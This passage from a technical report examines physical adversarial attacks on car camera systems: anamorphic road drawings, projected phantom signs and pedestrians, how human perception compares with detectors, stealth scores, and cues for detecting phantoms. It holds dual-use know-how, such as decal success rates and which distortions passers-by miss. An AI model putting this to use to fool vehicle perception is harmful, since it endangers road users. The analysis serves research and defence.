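The figures here are the report's own calculation from the same triangles, not measurements. Suppose someone with eyes at height E is s metres from the near edge of a drawing of length L. If the drawing looks like an upright figure standing on that edge, its apparent height is

E × L / (s + L).

For the 20-metre drawing and an eye or camera at 1.4 metres, the figure changes like this on approach:

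| Distance to near edge | Apparent height | Apparent width at top, compared with the intended width |
|---|---|---|
| 32 m | 0.54 m | 2.2 times |
| 16 m | 0.78 m | 1.6 times |
| 8 m | 1.00 m | Equal |
| 4 m | 1.17 m | 0.6 times |
| 2 m | 1.27 m | 0.3 times |

A real object keeps the same height as the camera moves, so a moving camera can be used to tell it from a drawing. The drawing's inner proportions also change with distance. A waist placed halfway up the figure appears 39% of the way up from 16 metres away and 63% of the way up from 4 metres.

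Apparent height is also proportional to the viewer's eye height. From the intended distance, a lorry driver with eyes at 2.5 metres would see a figure 1.79 metres tall, but no wider than it looks to a car's camera.

The figure appears to lean towards a viewer who stands to one side. The tangent of its angle from upright is the viewer's sideways distance from the drawing's centre line divided by the viewer's eye height, however far ahead the drawing is. A camera half a metre off the centre line sees a lean of 20 degrees. A pedestrian 3 metres to the side, with eyes at 1.6 metres, would see a lean of 62 degrees, and the drawing would look more like a long streak on the road than a standing figure.

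The driver's view is much closer to the camera's. A driver whose eyes are 1.2 metres above the road and 0.4 metres to the side of the camera would see a figure 0.86 metres tall, leaning by 18 degrees. The figure would be distorted but probably still recognisable as a child.

### The painted child in West Vancouver

In September 2010, a Canadian road-safety campaign placed such a drawing, of a girl chasing a ball, on a street near a primary school in West Vancouver for a week. Lindell (2010), in *3D image of girl chasing ball used to jolt reckless drivers*, reports that the organisers expected drivers to see an unclear mark from far away, a clear image within 30 metres, and then a picture that "recedes into the pavement". TheJournal.ie's *3D image of girl painted on road to shock drivers* describes the image as elongated for pedestrians and lifelike for drivers, which agrees with the geometry.

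The reports disagree about the distance at which the drawing looks realistic. Discover's *Speed Bumps of the Future*, published on the day of the launch, puts the most realistic view at around 100 feet (30 metres). Scientific American's later *Urban Illusions* gives the drawing's length as 45 feet (14 metres) and reports that the girl's shape began to form from about 50 feet (15 metres) away and stayed three-dimensional for another 40 feet (12 metres).

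If the girl filled the whole length, a driver whose eyes were 1.2 metres above the road would have seen her appear to grow from about 0.57 to 0.98 metres over those last 12 metres, which take about a second and a half at the street's limit of 30 km/h. If Scientific American's distances are right, a figure can seem solid to people while its apparent height increases by 70%. The distances come from press accounts rather than an experiment, and drivers passed a sign announcing a traffic-safety programme, so they had some reason to expect something unusual.

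Milder versions of the same stretch are common. Scientific American points out that words such as "children crossing" are elongated on the road so that approaching drivers can read them easily.

### How people allow for a picture's slant

People seldom notice that a poster looks narrow when they walk past it, although a flat picture turned 22 degrees away from the viewer narrows to about 93% of its width in the eye, and one turned 60 degrees narrows to half. People rarely view pictures from the centre of projection, so most pictures would look wrong most of the time if geometry alone determined their appearance.

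Vishwanath, Girshick and Banks (2005), in *Why pictures look right when viewed from the wrong place*, tested how people compensate for seeing a picture from the wrong position. They asked viewers about the shapes of pictured objects from different positions, and varied how well the viewers could judge the slant of the picture's surface. When viewers could use both eyes to judge the slant, the perceived shapes hardly changed over a wide range of viewing angles. The viewers corrected for the surface's slant where the object appeared, in effect widening an object that the slant had narrowed, rather than working out the right viewpoint from the perspective in the picture.

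Busey and colleagues had proposed a simpler explanation for moderate slants, that people do not notice the distortion. They altered photographs of faces to look slanted, then printed them on flat pages so that the surface gave no cue to the slant. Sixteen people rated the distortion from 1 (none) to 7, with averages of 2.0 for unaltered faces, 2.7 for a slant of 22 degrees and 5.3 for one of 44 degrees. Faces looked more distorted when the simulated slant was from above or below (4.4) than when it was from the side (3.6). In a second experiment, faces slanted sideways by 22 degrees looked no more distorted than unaltered ones.

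Both explanations can be right. Small distortions may need no correction, while large ones are obvious unless the viewer can see the slant and allow for it. The correction also seems incomplete. In *Facing the Spectator*, whose main group had 131 participants, pictured faces looked leaner as the slant increased. In *Perception of Perspective Distortions in Image-Based Rendering*, Vangorp, Richardt and colleagues (2013) showed people photographs of building fronts from the wrong viewpoint. The buildings looked distorted, but less than a geometric model predicted.

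Compensation fails when people cannot see the surface. WebExhibits' *Perceiving The Window in Order To See The World* describes a ceiling by the painter Andrea Pozzo, on which painted architecture seems to continue the real building. A disc on the floor marks the correct viewpoint. Viewers standing elsewhere cannot see the painted surface well enough to correct for it, so the architecture seems about to fall over. A phantom on a dark wall at night may look wrong for the same reason, if an onlooker sees the picture but not the wall's slant.

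If a projector does not face its screen squarely, the picture looks distorted to the whole audience, according to WebExhibits. Viewers who can plainly see the screen's surface correct for its slant relative to themselves, but this does not remove the distortion in the projected picture. An ordinary picture projected at an angle onto a building would have the same defect unless someone had corrected it in advance.

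People are also less likely to notice distortion when they are looking far away from it. In *Viewers perceive shape in pictures according to per-fixation perspective* (2025), Martin, Gutierrez and colleagues asked participants in virtual-reality headsets to judge whether a red shape on a picture surface slanted by 20 degrees was too wide or too narrow to be a sphere. Participants were accurate when they looked within about 20 degrees of the shape. When they looked 50 degrees away, a shape only 85% as wide as it was tall seemed round. In another test, the perspective of an object in a corner changed during a simulated blink while participants moved their eyes towards it. They noticed only 17% of the changes. A driver watching the car ahead might therefore miss distortions in a roadside picture.

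For an anamorphic image, compensation works against the illusion. Someone who can clearly see that the road is flat has good reason to see the drawing as a long shape lying on it. The illusion should be strongest when the surface's slant is hard to judge, for example from a distance or with one eye closed. A single camera captures each frame from one viewpoint, so it lacks the binocular information that made compensation so effective in Vishwanath and colleagues' experiment.

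### Anamorphic cars in a simulator

For their simulator tests, Shuvo and Hossain stretched photographs of cars for a particular viewpoint and searched for the distance, width and height that most misled YOLOv2, an older detector. They then tried these road decals on four other detectors, at speeds from 20 to 50 mph. They counted the attack as successful in a frame if the detector identified the decal as a real object with high confidence.

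| Detector | Average success from 3 to 9 m | Distance at which peak success began |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 71% | 8 m |
| SSD | 54% | 7 m |
| YOLOv5 | 52% | 7 m |
| RetinaNet | 27% | 6 m |

The success rate of more than 90% in the abstract applies to the best conditions. The average over the whole range was considerably lower, even for the most easily fooled detector. Shuvo and Hossain attribute RetinaNet's low rate to its weaker detection in general, not to resistance to the illusion.

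Weather and light had a moderate effect. Sunlight does not wash out a decal as it can a projection, and average success was 71% in sunny and cloudy weather. It was 62% in the evening, 63% at night and 56% in rain, when reflections and blur weakened the picture.

The short range fits the geometry, since the picture comes into proportion only near the planned distance. It also limits how long the detector is fooled. A car at 30 to 40 mph covers 8 metres in 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, which Shuvo and Hossain consider too little time to manoeuvre safely. Their figure of 0.18 seconds for 50 mph corresponds to only 4 metres, but they report complete success by 7 metres at every speed, a distance that would take 0.31 seconds at 50 mph.

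Both times are shorter than the 416 milliseconds that the Tesla in Nassi and colleagues' test needed for reliable detection. A car that waits for several consistent frames might drive over the picture before reacting to it. Shuvo and Hossain simulated cars that do react, by broadcasting emergency warnings to other vehicles. The extra messages increased the worst delays in safety information by 68% to 89%.

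They do not give the camera height or the dimensions of their pictures. These measurements matter because many cars are about as tall as the camera is high in the worked example, which would make a full-size picture impossible or extremely long. The decals may have shown cars at less than full size, which a detector could still recognise by shape. A map of the image areas that most influenced YOLOv5 highlighted the wheels and rear edges, so the detector may not need the whole car in correct proportion.

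Shuvo and Hossain also write that the pictures look like ordinary road markings to people, but they did not test this on anyone. The claim is doubtful for a driver, whose eyes are close to the camera and receive a similar image. The drawing in West Vancouver was meant to be recognisable from the driver's seat. Pedestrians would see a stretched picture of a car, which may be hard to identify but does not resemble a lane line or an arrow. The claim is more plausible for a car with nobody in the front seats, because only people outside could notice the picture.

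An attacker may attract less notice with a pattern that shows no object. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes AdvRoad, a method that computes posters resembling the road surface. The posters cause camera-based 3D detectors, which estimate where objects are in space, to report objects that do not exist. The attack also worked in physical tests. A driver would not see a hidden picture from any position, because the poster contains no recognisable figure.

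## What people notice and what machines notice

Noticing that something is odd about a projected image and naming the object correctly are separate abilities, and a person may do one or both. A driver who sees coloured blocks of light on a stop sign may find them strange but still recognise the sign and stop. If the driver mistakes a phantom for a real pedestrian, they brake without noticing anything odd, as the car would.

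A human driver only needs to read the sign correctly, whether or not they notice the light. In a robotaxi, no one is reading the signs to steer or brake, so the attack may continue until someone notices the light and reports it.

A classifier cannot report both a stop sign and the strange light on it, because its labels normally do not include that combination. Most experiments that compare people with classifiers therefore measure whether the change that fools a model also shifts people's guesses towards the model's wrong label. People's guesses can shift this way even when they can still name the object correctly if asked directly.

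### Guessing a model's wrong label

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can guess a model's mistakes. They showed 200 people 48 meaningless patterns that AlexNet, an early image classifier, had labelled as familiar objects such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". For each pattern, participants chose between AlexNet's label and the label of another pattern in the set. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Someone who recognised AlexNet's label in 48% of trials and guessed in the rest would get the same score.

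Further experiments made the task harder or used different images. The table shows the percentages of people and images for which agreement with the model was above chance.

| Task | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between the model's label and a random one | 98% | 94% |
| Choose between the model's first and second choices | 91% | 71% |
| Guess the model's label from all 48 | 88% | 79% |
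| Answer "What is this?" from all 48 labels | 90% | 81% |
| Match patterns resembling television static to labels | 81% | 100% |
| Guess how the model misread altered handwritten digits | 89% | 73% |

These figures are not percentages of correct answers, because a person choosing from 48 labels can beat chance and still be wrong most of the time. Agreement was also above chance in the remaining experiments, which included photographs with a small altered patch and three-dimensional objects like the turtle of Athalye and colleagues.

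The digit task is the closest of the six in the table to a projected perturbation, because each digit was a recognisable object with something added. The result shows that people could see the changes and had some sense of what they resembled. It does not show that anyone misread the digits, because participants had to choose a digit other than the original. The published version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* suggests that people could help defend against such attacks.

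A reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, disputes how much the agreement means. It reports that agreement was weak and varied greatly from person to person and from image to image. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. For example, an orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, regardless of what else the model detected in it. In five new experiments that controlled for the choice of images and labels, agreement fell almost to chance.

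Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this objection. Their second task often offered two similar labels, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", so colour alone was less useful. People still agreed with the model on 71% of the images, compared with 94% for random labels. Superficial features therefore probably explain much of the agreement, though perhaps not all of it.

### Images shown for a fraction of a second

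People rarely misname a clear photograph when they have unlimited time to study it. To detect weaker effects, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 participants each image for only about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random black-and-white patterns (*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 2018). Participants then had about two seconds to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

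The researchers designed the alterations to fool ten networks at once, so that they would be more likely to fool another model, and perhaps a person. They also made the networks' input blurrier towards the edges, as human vision is away from the centre of gaze. The alterations changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is enough for people to notice.

Any visible change might cause errors just by making the picture worse. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues turned each alteration upside down before adding it to the photograph. Flipping an alteration keeps its size and texture but largely removes its effect on models.

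*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports results for what appears to be the same experiment. People's error rate was an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the real alterations than with the upside-down ones. Some of the difference may have come from alterations that hid important parts of the animal or vegetable. Without a time limit, 50 other people still misclassified 13.5% of the altered cat and dog images and 8.9% of the controls.

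The exposure was half as long as the shortest Tesla phantom that Nassi and colleagues report, at 125 milliseconds. But the participants were looking at the spot where each image would appear, and they knew what to look for. A stop sign that flashes on a billboard for 125 or 500 milliseconds is probably there long enough for someone watching the billboard to see. If drivers miss it, that is probably because they are looking elsewhere or do not expect it.

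### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested alterations of only 2 to 16 levels, with no time limit. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph side by side and chose, for example, the more cat-like one. Each of three experiments had almost 400 participants and a different comparison:

- In one, both versions showed the object in question, such as a cat. One alteration made models more confident that it was a cat, and the other made them less confident.
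- In another, the photograph showed something else. One version had an alteration towards "cat", and the other had the same alteration flipped left to right.
- In the last, the two alterations pushed models towards different wrong labels, such as "sheep" and "chair". The question switched between the two labels, so a general preference for the clearer picture could not explain the results.

In all three experiments, people favoured the same version as the models more often than chance would predict, by an estimated 3 to 5 percentage points in the first and 5 to 7 in the others. Even a change of 2 levels had a measurable effect.

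The effect on people was far weaker than on models. In the last experiment, at 2 levels, people chose the expected version in 52% of trials, while a neural network not used to compute the alterations chose it in 85.3%. By the same reasoning as for the 74% above, these rates would result if people responded to the alteration in 4% of trials and the network in 71%, and both guessed in the rest.

When people classified the altered images one at a time, they made relatively few errors, even at 16 levels. The small alterations therefore influenced how people compared two pictures without changing what they thought the pictures showed. These results give little reason to expect that a faint projected pattern would make a driver misread a sign.

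The type of model also mattered. In a further experiment with 396 people, Veerabadran and colleagues compared alterations from a convolutional network, which builds up an image from small neighbouring areas, with those from a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. People more often chose the self-attention version as looking more like the target. Its alterations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people tended to choose the version with stronger edges. A projector's blur would weaken these fine edges, so the effect might be smaller with projected light.

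### What a fair comparison requires

A test can easily make people and machines look more different than they are. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) demonstrated this with sound. Earlier researchers had distorted voice commands so that they sounded like noise to people but a speech-recognition program understood them. None of the listeners could write down the words, so the researchers concluded that people could not understand the commands.

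Lepori and Firestone argued that asking listeners to write down the words is too demanding a test, because people often perceive more than they can report. So they ran five experiments with easier tasks, each with 100 participants. Listeners could tell the distorted speech from the same recordings played backwards, supply the last word of a familiar phrase, and solve simple sums spoken in the distorted voice.

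A passer-by who reports nothing unusual about a sign with a pattern projected onto it might still pick it out correctly beside an unlit one. Researchers therefore need a side-by-side test to support a claim that the pattern is imperceptible. If they claim that an attack would go unnoticed in the street, they need to test whether people mention the pattern without being prompted, preferably while those people are busy doing something else.

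A fair comparison also gives people and models comparable information and asks them for the same kind of answer. Elsayed and colleagues, for example, gave their networks blurred input. Likewise, a model that must choose one label should be compared with people who must do the same, but this leaves out people's ability to call something a stop sign and add that it looks strange. Testing people both with and without that restriction is useful if researchers keep the question of which label people choose separate from whether they notice something strange.

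The models in these experiments are also several years old. Veerabadran and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained on more images resist adversarial changes better, so the gap between 52% and 85.3% may not hold for current models.

### Wrong shadows and reflections

Someone studying a suspicious image could look for shadows that point the wrong way, but people are bad at this. Farid and Bravo (2010) showed people computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. People identified the false scenes almost every time when shadows ran in opposite directions, but did little better than chance when the shadows came from two lamps on the same side of the room.

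Seven online experiments published in 2019 gave people plenty of help in judging shadows in realistic street scenes. In one, 102 participants knew which lamp post to check and had unlimited time to compare its shadow with the others. They caught 46% of the wrong shadows but also rejected 25% of the correct ones. When other participants rotated a shadow to where they thought it belonged, only about half placed it within 10 degrees of the right direction.

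People found it no easier to judge whether a street sign's reflection in a building agreed with the other reflections. Their accuracy was 50%, the same as chance, when the reflection was out of line by an average of 1 degree. It rose to 62% at 2.4 degrees and 73% at 3.5 degrees, but the scenes with the larger errors also differed in viewpoint from those with the smallest.

In *The Perception of Lighting Inconsistencies in Composite Outdoor Scenes*, Tan, Lalonde and colleagues (2015) tested whether people notice mismatched sunlight. They cut a building out of one webcam picture and pasted it into another picture of the same place at a different time of day. This kept the building's shape and position correct, so only the light could reveal the edit. Five people judged 240 images, with up to 10 seconds for each.

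On average across the different times of day, people caught 67% of the altered images and wrongly called 28% of the unaltered ones fake. Results varied widely between scenes. When the building had early-afternoon light and its surroundings had late-afternoon light, all five people spotted the mismatch in one scene and none did in another. Larger buildings were easier to judge.

A second experiment used a detailed computer model of Dublin, which let the researchers move the sun freely. Fourteen people saw three images for up to 8 seconds and picked the least realistic. The light on one building differed from the rest of the scene by 30, 60 or 90 degrees in compass direction, or by 15, 30 or 45 degrees in height. Larger errors were generally easier to notice, but people noticed the smallest error in some scenes and missed the largest in others, depending on which way the building's main wall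 faced. They were less sensitive to the sun's height than to its compass direction.

Ostrovsky and colleagues (2005) had earlier suggested why people miss such errors. In Tan and colleagues' summary of this idea, people use the light near an object to make sense of that object, and gain nothing from checking whether the lighting is consistent across the whole scene. Ostrovsky and colleagues also suspected that when objects inserted into films look wrong, mismatched brightness may be the cause rather than the direction of the light.

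If that is right, an onlooker may not notice that a phantom pedestrian has no shadow, but may well notice that it glows on a dark street. However, the experiments used edited or computer-generated pictures rather than projections. People in the street can also move their heads and use both eyes, which would probably help them spot a phantom.

### Which distortions people catch

People are most likely to notice a projection when they can see that it looks wrong without having to reason about light. For example, coloured blocks on a stop sign stand out because people know what a stop sign normally looks like. *VIPA* rates the stealth of Nichols and Jasper's attack as low because its pixels and squares are obvious, and the stealth of OPAD and AdvCP as medium because of their structured patterns and overall colour cast. These ratings seem to be the researchers' own judgements, but they are consistent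 with this explanation.

People should also notice an object in the wrong place. Tan and colleagues list a structure floating in mid-air among the errors that can make an edited picture look unnatural. A pedestrian standing halfway up a wall, or a stop sign on a tree trunk, would look similarly out of place. A detector that classifies each object mainly by its shape and colours may be unaffected by the object's position.

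People can also recognize a picture by seeing the surface it is on. If brick joints run through a pedestrian's face, or a door handle sits in the middle of a stop sign, the pedestrian or sign is only an image. The ability to see a surface and correct for its slant, described in the previous section, also lets people recognize that they are looking at a picture. This cue may disappear at night, from a distance or on a smooth wall.

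People are likely to miss a shadow whose direction is moderately wrong, a reflection that is a few degrees off, or sunlight from the wrong height. They may also miss very small changes in brightness and anything that appears briefly away from where they are looking. A careful forger could leave several such errors in a phantom without alerting a passer-by, even though the errors are measurable in a photograph.

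The evidence for what people miss is stronger than the evidence for what they catch. Controlled experiments measured people's errors with shadows, reflections and sunlight, but the points about misplaced objects and visible surfaces are partly inference. It is also unclear how the measured error rates would differ on a street. Unlike passers-by, the participants knew that some images were fake, but they saw only flat pictures.

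### What the stealth scores measure

Attack papers usually assess visibility with scores that a computer calculates from two photographs, one under plain grey light and one under the pattern. *VIPA* uses four such scores, three of which appear below for its untargeted attacks, as ranges over the thresholds tested.

| Method | Colour difference (ΔE) | Structural similarity | Peak signal-to-noise ratio |
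|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 1.58–1.94 | 0.956–0.969 | 37.5–39.7 dB |
| CAPAA | 1.64 | 0.968–0.969 | 39.1–39.2 dB |
| VIPA | 1.58–1.59 | 0.973 | 39.9–40.0 dB |

The peak signal-to-noise ratio depends only on the size of the pixel changes. It is

20 × log₁₀(255 / r),

where r is the root-mean-square difference between the photographs, a kind of average that gives large changes extra weight. A score of 40 decibels means that r is 2.55 of 255 levels. The score is the same whether the changes form random noise or spell out a word.

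Colour difference takes more account of human vision. It first converts each colour to a scale of lightness, redness and yellowness, where equal distances are meant to look like about equal differences in colour. *VIPA* uses a version called CIEDE2000, which then corrects for parts of the scale where people are more or less sensitive.

By a common rule of thumb, a careful observer in good light can just see a difference of about 1 between two plain patches placed side by side. *VIPA*'s 1.6 is somewhat above that. On a mid-grey surface, a difference of 1.6 corresponds to raising a standard screen value from 119 to 123, or about 7% more light. People can often see a sharp edge when the light differs by only 1% or 2%.

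A typical VIPA pattern therefore seems to be near the limit of visibility. Someone looking closely would probably see it on a smooth, plain object, especially where lighter and darker patches meet. People could easily miss it on a textured object or at a glance.

The average also doesn't show how the change is spread across the image. If a pattern leaves nine-tenths of the image untouched and changes the rest by 16, the average is still 1.6, but the changed part would be obvious. Han and colleagues report a score meant to measure this, the largest change at any pixel, which is about 2.7. If it uses the same 255-level scale, that is hardly more than the root-mean-square change of 2.55, so almost every pixel would have to change by nearly the maximum, which is unlikely for a noise-like pattern. The score may instead be the largest change among the three colour channels at each pixel, averaged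 over all pixels, in which case it would not reveal a small bright spot.

Structural similarity compares two images in small windows. For windows x and y, the usual formula is

[(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)].

Here μ is a window's average brightness, σ² measures how much its brightness varies, and σₓᵧ measures how closely the variations in the two windows match. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

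This formula accounts for the way texture hides faint patterns. With the standard constant, C₂ = 58.5, random noise of 2.55 levels on a perfectly plain surface gives a score of 58.5 / (58.5 + 6.5) = 0.90. On a surface whose own brightness varies by 20 levels, the same noise gives 0.99. *VIPA*'s average of 0.973 could therefore combine textured areas where the pattern is well hidden with plain areas where it is easier to see.

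None of these scores accounts for meaning. A faint smudge gets the same score on a blank wall as on the face of a stop sign, where people know exactly what should be there. The scores also leave out the glow beneath the pattern, a weakness they share with OPAD's measurements.

Veerabadran and colleagues provide direct evidence that changes of equal size can look different. In the experiment with flipped alterations, one version of each photograph contained a pattern and the other contained its mirror image, so the pixel changes had the same overall size. People found the version with the unflipped pattern more distorted, although a score based only on the size of the changes would rate the two versions as equal.

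The researchers also tested whether people responded more strongly to alterations that scored as more conspicuous on a version of structural similarity, and found no credible evidence that they did. This is weaker evidence against the score because the test measured which alterations sway people's choices, not which ones they can see. It does show that a change can influence people without scoring as conspicuous.

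A proper test of a projector attack would put observers in front of the real object. Some would see it in ordinary light, some under the plain grey glow and some under the pattern. Each would first say whether anything looked unusual, then try to pick out the patterned object from two or three alternatives. The researchers would have to report false alarms as well as correct detections, since Tan and colleagues' participants called more than a quarter of the unaltered images fake. Image scores are still useful for comparing methods on the same scene, and a computer can calculate them thousands of times while searching for a pattern.

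### Shadows that models take for lane lines

Ordinary light can mislead a model without an attacker. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (July 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured how ordinary shadows, reflections, road damage and traffic affect models that find lane lines. They built 94 road scenes in the CARLA simulator, with and without these disturbances. The shadows included those of fences, wires, street lights and railings. The gaps in the railings let through bright stripes that look much like painted lines.

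The researchers trained seven lane-detection models on 40,000 undisturbed images, then tested them on the test scenes, measuring accuracy and F1 score. Accuracy is the share of points along the lane lines that a model places within 20 pixels of the correct position. The F1 score combines the share of real lines that the model finds with the share of its reported lines that are real. A line counts as found only if more than 85% of its points are correct. The table gives the average drop over the seven models, in percentage points.

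| Disturbance | Drop in accuracy | Drop in F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Traffic | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Shadows | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflections | 6.9 | 13.4 |

Shadows reduced accuracy the most, and reflections reduced the F1 score the most, but the differences between them were small. Both did much more harm than cracks, tyre marks and other road damage. The F1 score fell further than accuracy because each line counts as either detected or missed. If a model's share of correct points on a line falls from 90% to 80%, accuracy for that line drops by 10 points, but the whole line counts as missed in the F1 score.

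The averages also combine disturbances of very different severity. Across all four kinds, the mildest versions lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and the most severe by 19.1.

By contrast, shadows lowered the scores of vision-language models for driving by only 0.6 points on average, less than any other disturbance did. But these models answered questions about the scene, and ChatGPT graded the answers. A model can describe a road well and still put a lane line in the wrong place, so the two sets of results do not show which type of model handles shadows better.

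Zhang and colleagues also let some of the models steer. They reproduced four of the routes on a tabletop model road, using adjustable lamps to make shadows and textured patches to imitate road damage. A small robot car with a lane-detection model completed 32 of 40 runs without these disturbances and 9 of 40 with them. Another car, which used vision-language models, completed 23 of 40 without them and 4 of 40 with them. The results show that misreading light can cause steering errors, but they are weak evidence about production cars, because both vehicles were small with simple controls and the second often failed even on a clear road.

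The benchmark's 100 human participants saw each image for 3 seconds and rated how natural it looked, giving the simulated scenes 3.89 out of 5 and real photographs 3.98. They were not asked to find the lanes, so the benchmark does not show how well people would do at that task. Such conditions can affect people too, since Zhang and colleagues found shadows and dazzling reflections among the contributing factors in American and British accident records.

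Still, most drivers can easily tell a fence's shadow from a painted line. Vision researchers have proposed that the brain identifies shadows early and then largely disregards them, so that objects look the same in different light. This would explain why people seldom mistake a shadow for an object but are poor at noticing when a shadow is wrong. Models can also partly learn to resist such disturbances. When Zhang and colleagues mixed misleading regions from difficult images into the training pictures of two lane-detection models, average accuracy under the disturbances rose by 4.2 points.

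## Cues in a single image

A photograph of a phantom usually contains measurable signs that the object is only a picture, including some that a passer-by would miss. Nassi and colleagues compared hundreds of phantoms with real objects and listed seven properties that can reveal a phantom: brightness, surface, location, size, viewing angle, focus and depth. A photograph of a phantom on a screen can also show traces of the screen. All of these cues have physical causes and disappear under some conditions.

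### Brightness and shading

A real sign reflects the light around it, so it looks dimmer at dusk or in the shade. A projected sign adds the projector's light, which can make it too bright for the time of day or for its position. The patent application *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023) suggests that a system could also shine a light at the object. The paint on a real sign would reflect that light in the sign's colours, whereas the wall behind a projected sign would reflect it in the wall's colours.

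The dark parts of a phantom are another clue, because a projector can only add light. If a phantom pedestrian on a white wall wears black trousers, the trousers are at least as bright as the wall would be without the projector. A picture also keeps its original shading. A pedestrian photographed in sunlight from the left still looks brighter on the left when the only street lamp is on the right, and casts no shadow on the ground.

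Brightness alone is an unreliable cue, because many real signs reflect headlights strongly back towards the car, and electronic speed-limit signs emit their own light. On a dark wall at night, the unlit parts of a phantom can look fully black, and a picture of a flat sign has almost no shading to check. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes an attacker who hides phantom road signs in an advertisement before it is printed. The printed poster adds no light of its own and reflects ambient light much as a real sign does.

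### Texture showing through

Surface markings, such as the joints in a brick wall, show through a projected picture. Leaves and rough walls also bend the picture's outline and break up its areas of plain colour.

This cue weakens with distance. With the 960-pixel focal length from the earlier example, a mortar joint 10 millimetres wide covers about two pixels at 5 metres but only half a pixel at 20 metres. Smooth painted walls and screens have no such texture to show through. Dirt, stickers and the shadows of branches can also make a real sign's surface look wrong.

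### Location and size

Software, like people, can detect a phantom by its implausible location, such as a treetop for a road sign. This cue fails if the phantom appears where a real sign might stand. It can also cause false alarms, because real stop signs sometimes appear in unusual places, such as in a crossing guard's hand or on a school bus.

The horizon provides a check on size. If a level camera is at height H above flat ground, the horizon crosses every standing object at that same height. An object's true height is therefore

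H × (its height in pixels) / (pixels from its base up to the horizon).

For example, with the camera 1.4 metres above the ground, a figure might be 204 pixels tall with its feet 168 pixels below the horizon. Its height is then 1.4 × 204 / 168 = 1.7 metres, which is normal for an adult.

Suppose a life-size picture of the same person appears on a wall 10 metres away, with the feet half a metre above the road. The feet are 86 pixels below the horizon and the figure is 163 pixels tall, so the formula gives a height of 2.6 metres, which is too tall for a pedestrian. For a picture lying on the road, the horizon sets the height limit described earlier.

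The formula assumes that the ground is flat and the object stands on it, so it can fail on hills. A picture will also pass if it happens to be a plausible size for its position. The formula is little use for signs, which hang at various heights. The patent application suggests comparing a sign's apparent size with its regulation size, but this requires the sign's distance, which the system would have to get from a second camera.

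### Viewing angle and focus

Most road signs face the oncoming traffic. A phantom sign takes the angle of the surface it appears on, so it looks too narrow on a wall that faces another way. The expected angle also depends on where the sign is in the frame, since a camera sees signs on its left and right from opposite sides. This cue usually fails for phantoms on billboards, which also face the traffic. Small angles are hard to measure at a distance, because a sign 30 pixels wide looks only two pixels narrower when turned by 20 degrees. Some real signs are also bent or twisted on their posts, so they can appear at the wrong angle too.

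A projector is in focus at only one distance. If its lens opening is A and its focus distance is z₀, a point of light that lands on a surface at distance z spreads into a spot of width

A × |z − z₀| / z₀.

If a projector with a 20-millimetre lens opening is focused at 10 metres, each point of its image blurs into a spot 4 millimetres wide on a recess 12 metres away. The camera in the examples above, viewing from 20 metres away, would record that spot as a fifth of a pixel wide, which is too little blur to detect.

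Blur is greater when the light strikes a surface at a shallow angle. If the same projector projects the 20-metre road drawing from the earlier example and is focused on the near end, 8 metres away, the spots at the far end, 28 metres away, are 50 millimetres wide. That is 1.7 pixels for a camera beside the projector. A detector might pick up this blur, but rain, motion and a poorly focused camera blur real objects just as much.

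### Traces of a screen

A screen consists of red, green and blue elements in a regular grid, and a camera samples the scene on a grid of its own. When the two grids have similar spacings in the image, wide false stripes called moiré can appear, as *Video Demoireing using Focused-Defocused Dual-Camera System* (2025) explains. If the screen's pixels are p metres apart and z metres away, their spacing in camera pixels is

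q = F × p / z,

where F is the camera's focal length in pixels. When q is close to 1, the stripes are q / |1 − q| camera pixels apart. (This is the simplest case. The colour filters on a real sensor make the pattern more complicated.)

When the same 960-pixel camera photographs a billboard with lamps 10 millimetres apart, the stripes are 16 pixels apart at a distance of 9 metres, 24 pixels at 10 metres and 4 pixels at 12 metres. At exactly 9.6 metres, q is 1 and the stripes become infinitely wide, so they vanish. From much closer, the camera can resolve the individual lamps, which appear as a pixel grid. From much farther away, each camera pixel averages several lamps, and both the stripes and the grid fade.

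*UniDemoiré* (2025) reports that screens with widely spaced pixels produce moiré at longer distances and that changing the focal length can make it appear or disappear. *Through the Lens* (2025) tested how moiré affects deepfake detectors and found that the strongest patterns came from two backlit screens with low pixel density.

A finer screen may produce no visible moiré at road distances. A 42-inch full-HD television, the size of the one that stopped the Tesla, has pixels about half a millimetre apart, so the camera in this example would have to be within about half a metre to record moiré from it. Poor focus also removes the stripes. According to *Moiré Zero* (2025), display manufacturers defocus their inspection cameras for this reason, although it makes the image less clear.

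A screen's flicker can also leave dark bands in the photograph, like the stripes from the flickering LEDs described earlier. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Combined Flicker-banding and Moiré Removal for Screen-Captured Images* that the bands and moiré often occur together.

Detectors that look for these traces work well at close range. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes one built to stop people from photographing a private image on a phone screen and passing it on. Its first layer starts with edge filters, which help reveal moiré, the pixel grid and the slight softening from photographing a picture of a scene instead of the scene itself. The network was trained on photographs and on pictures of those photographs on LCD and OLED screens. It classified about 99% of 450 test images correctly, compared with 94% for ResNet-18, a standard network.

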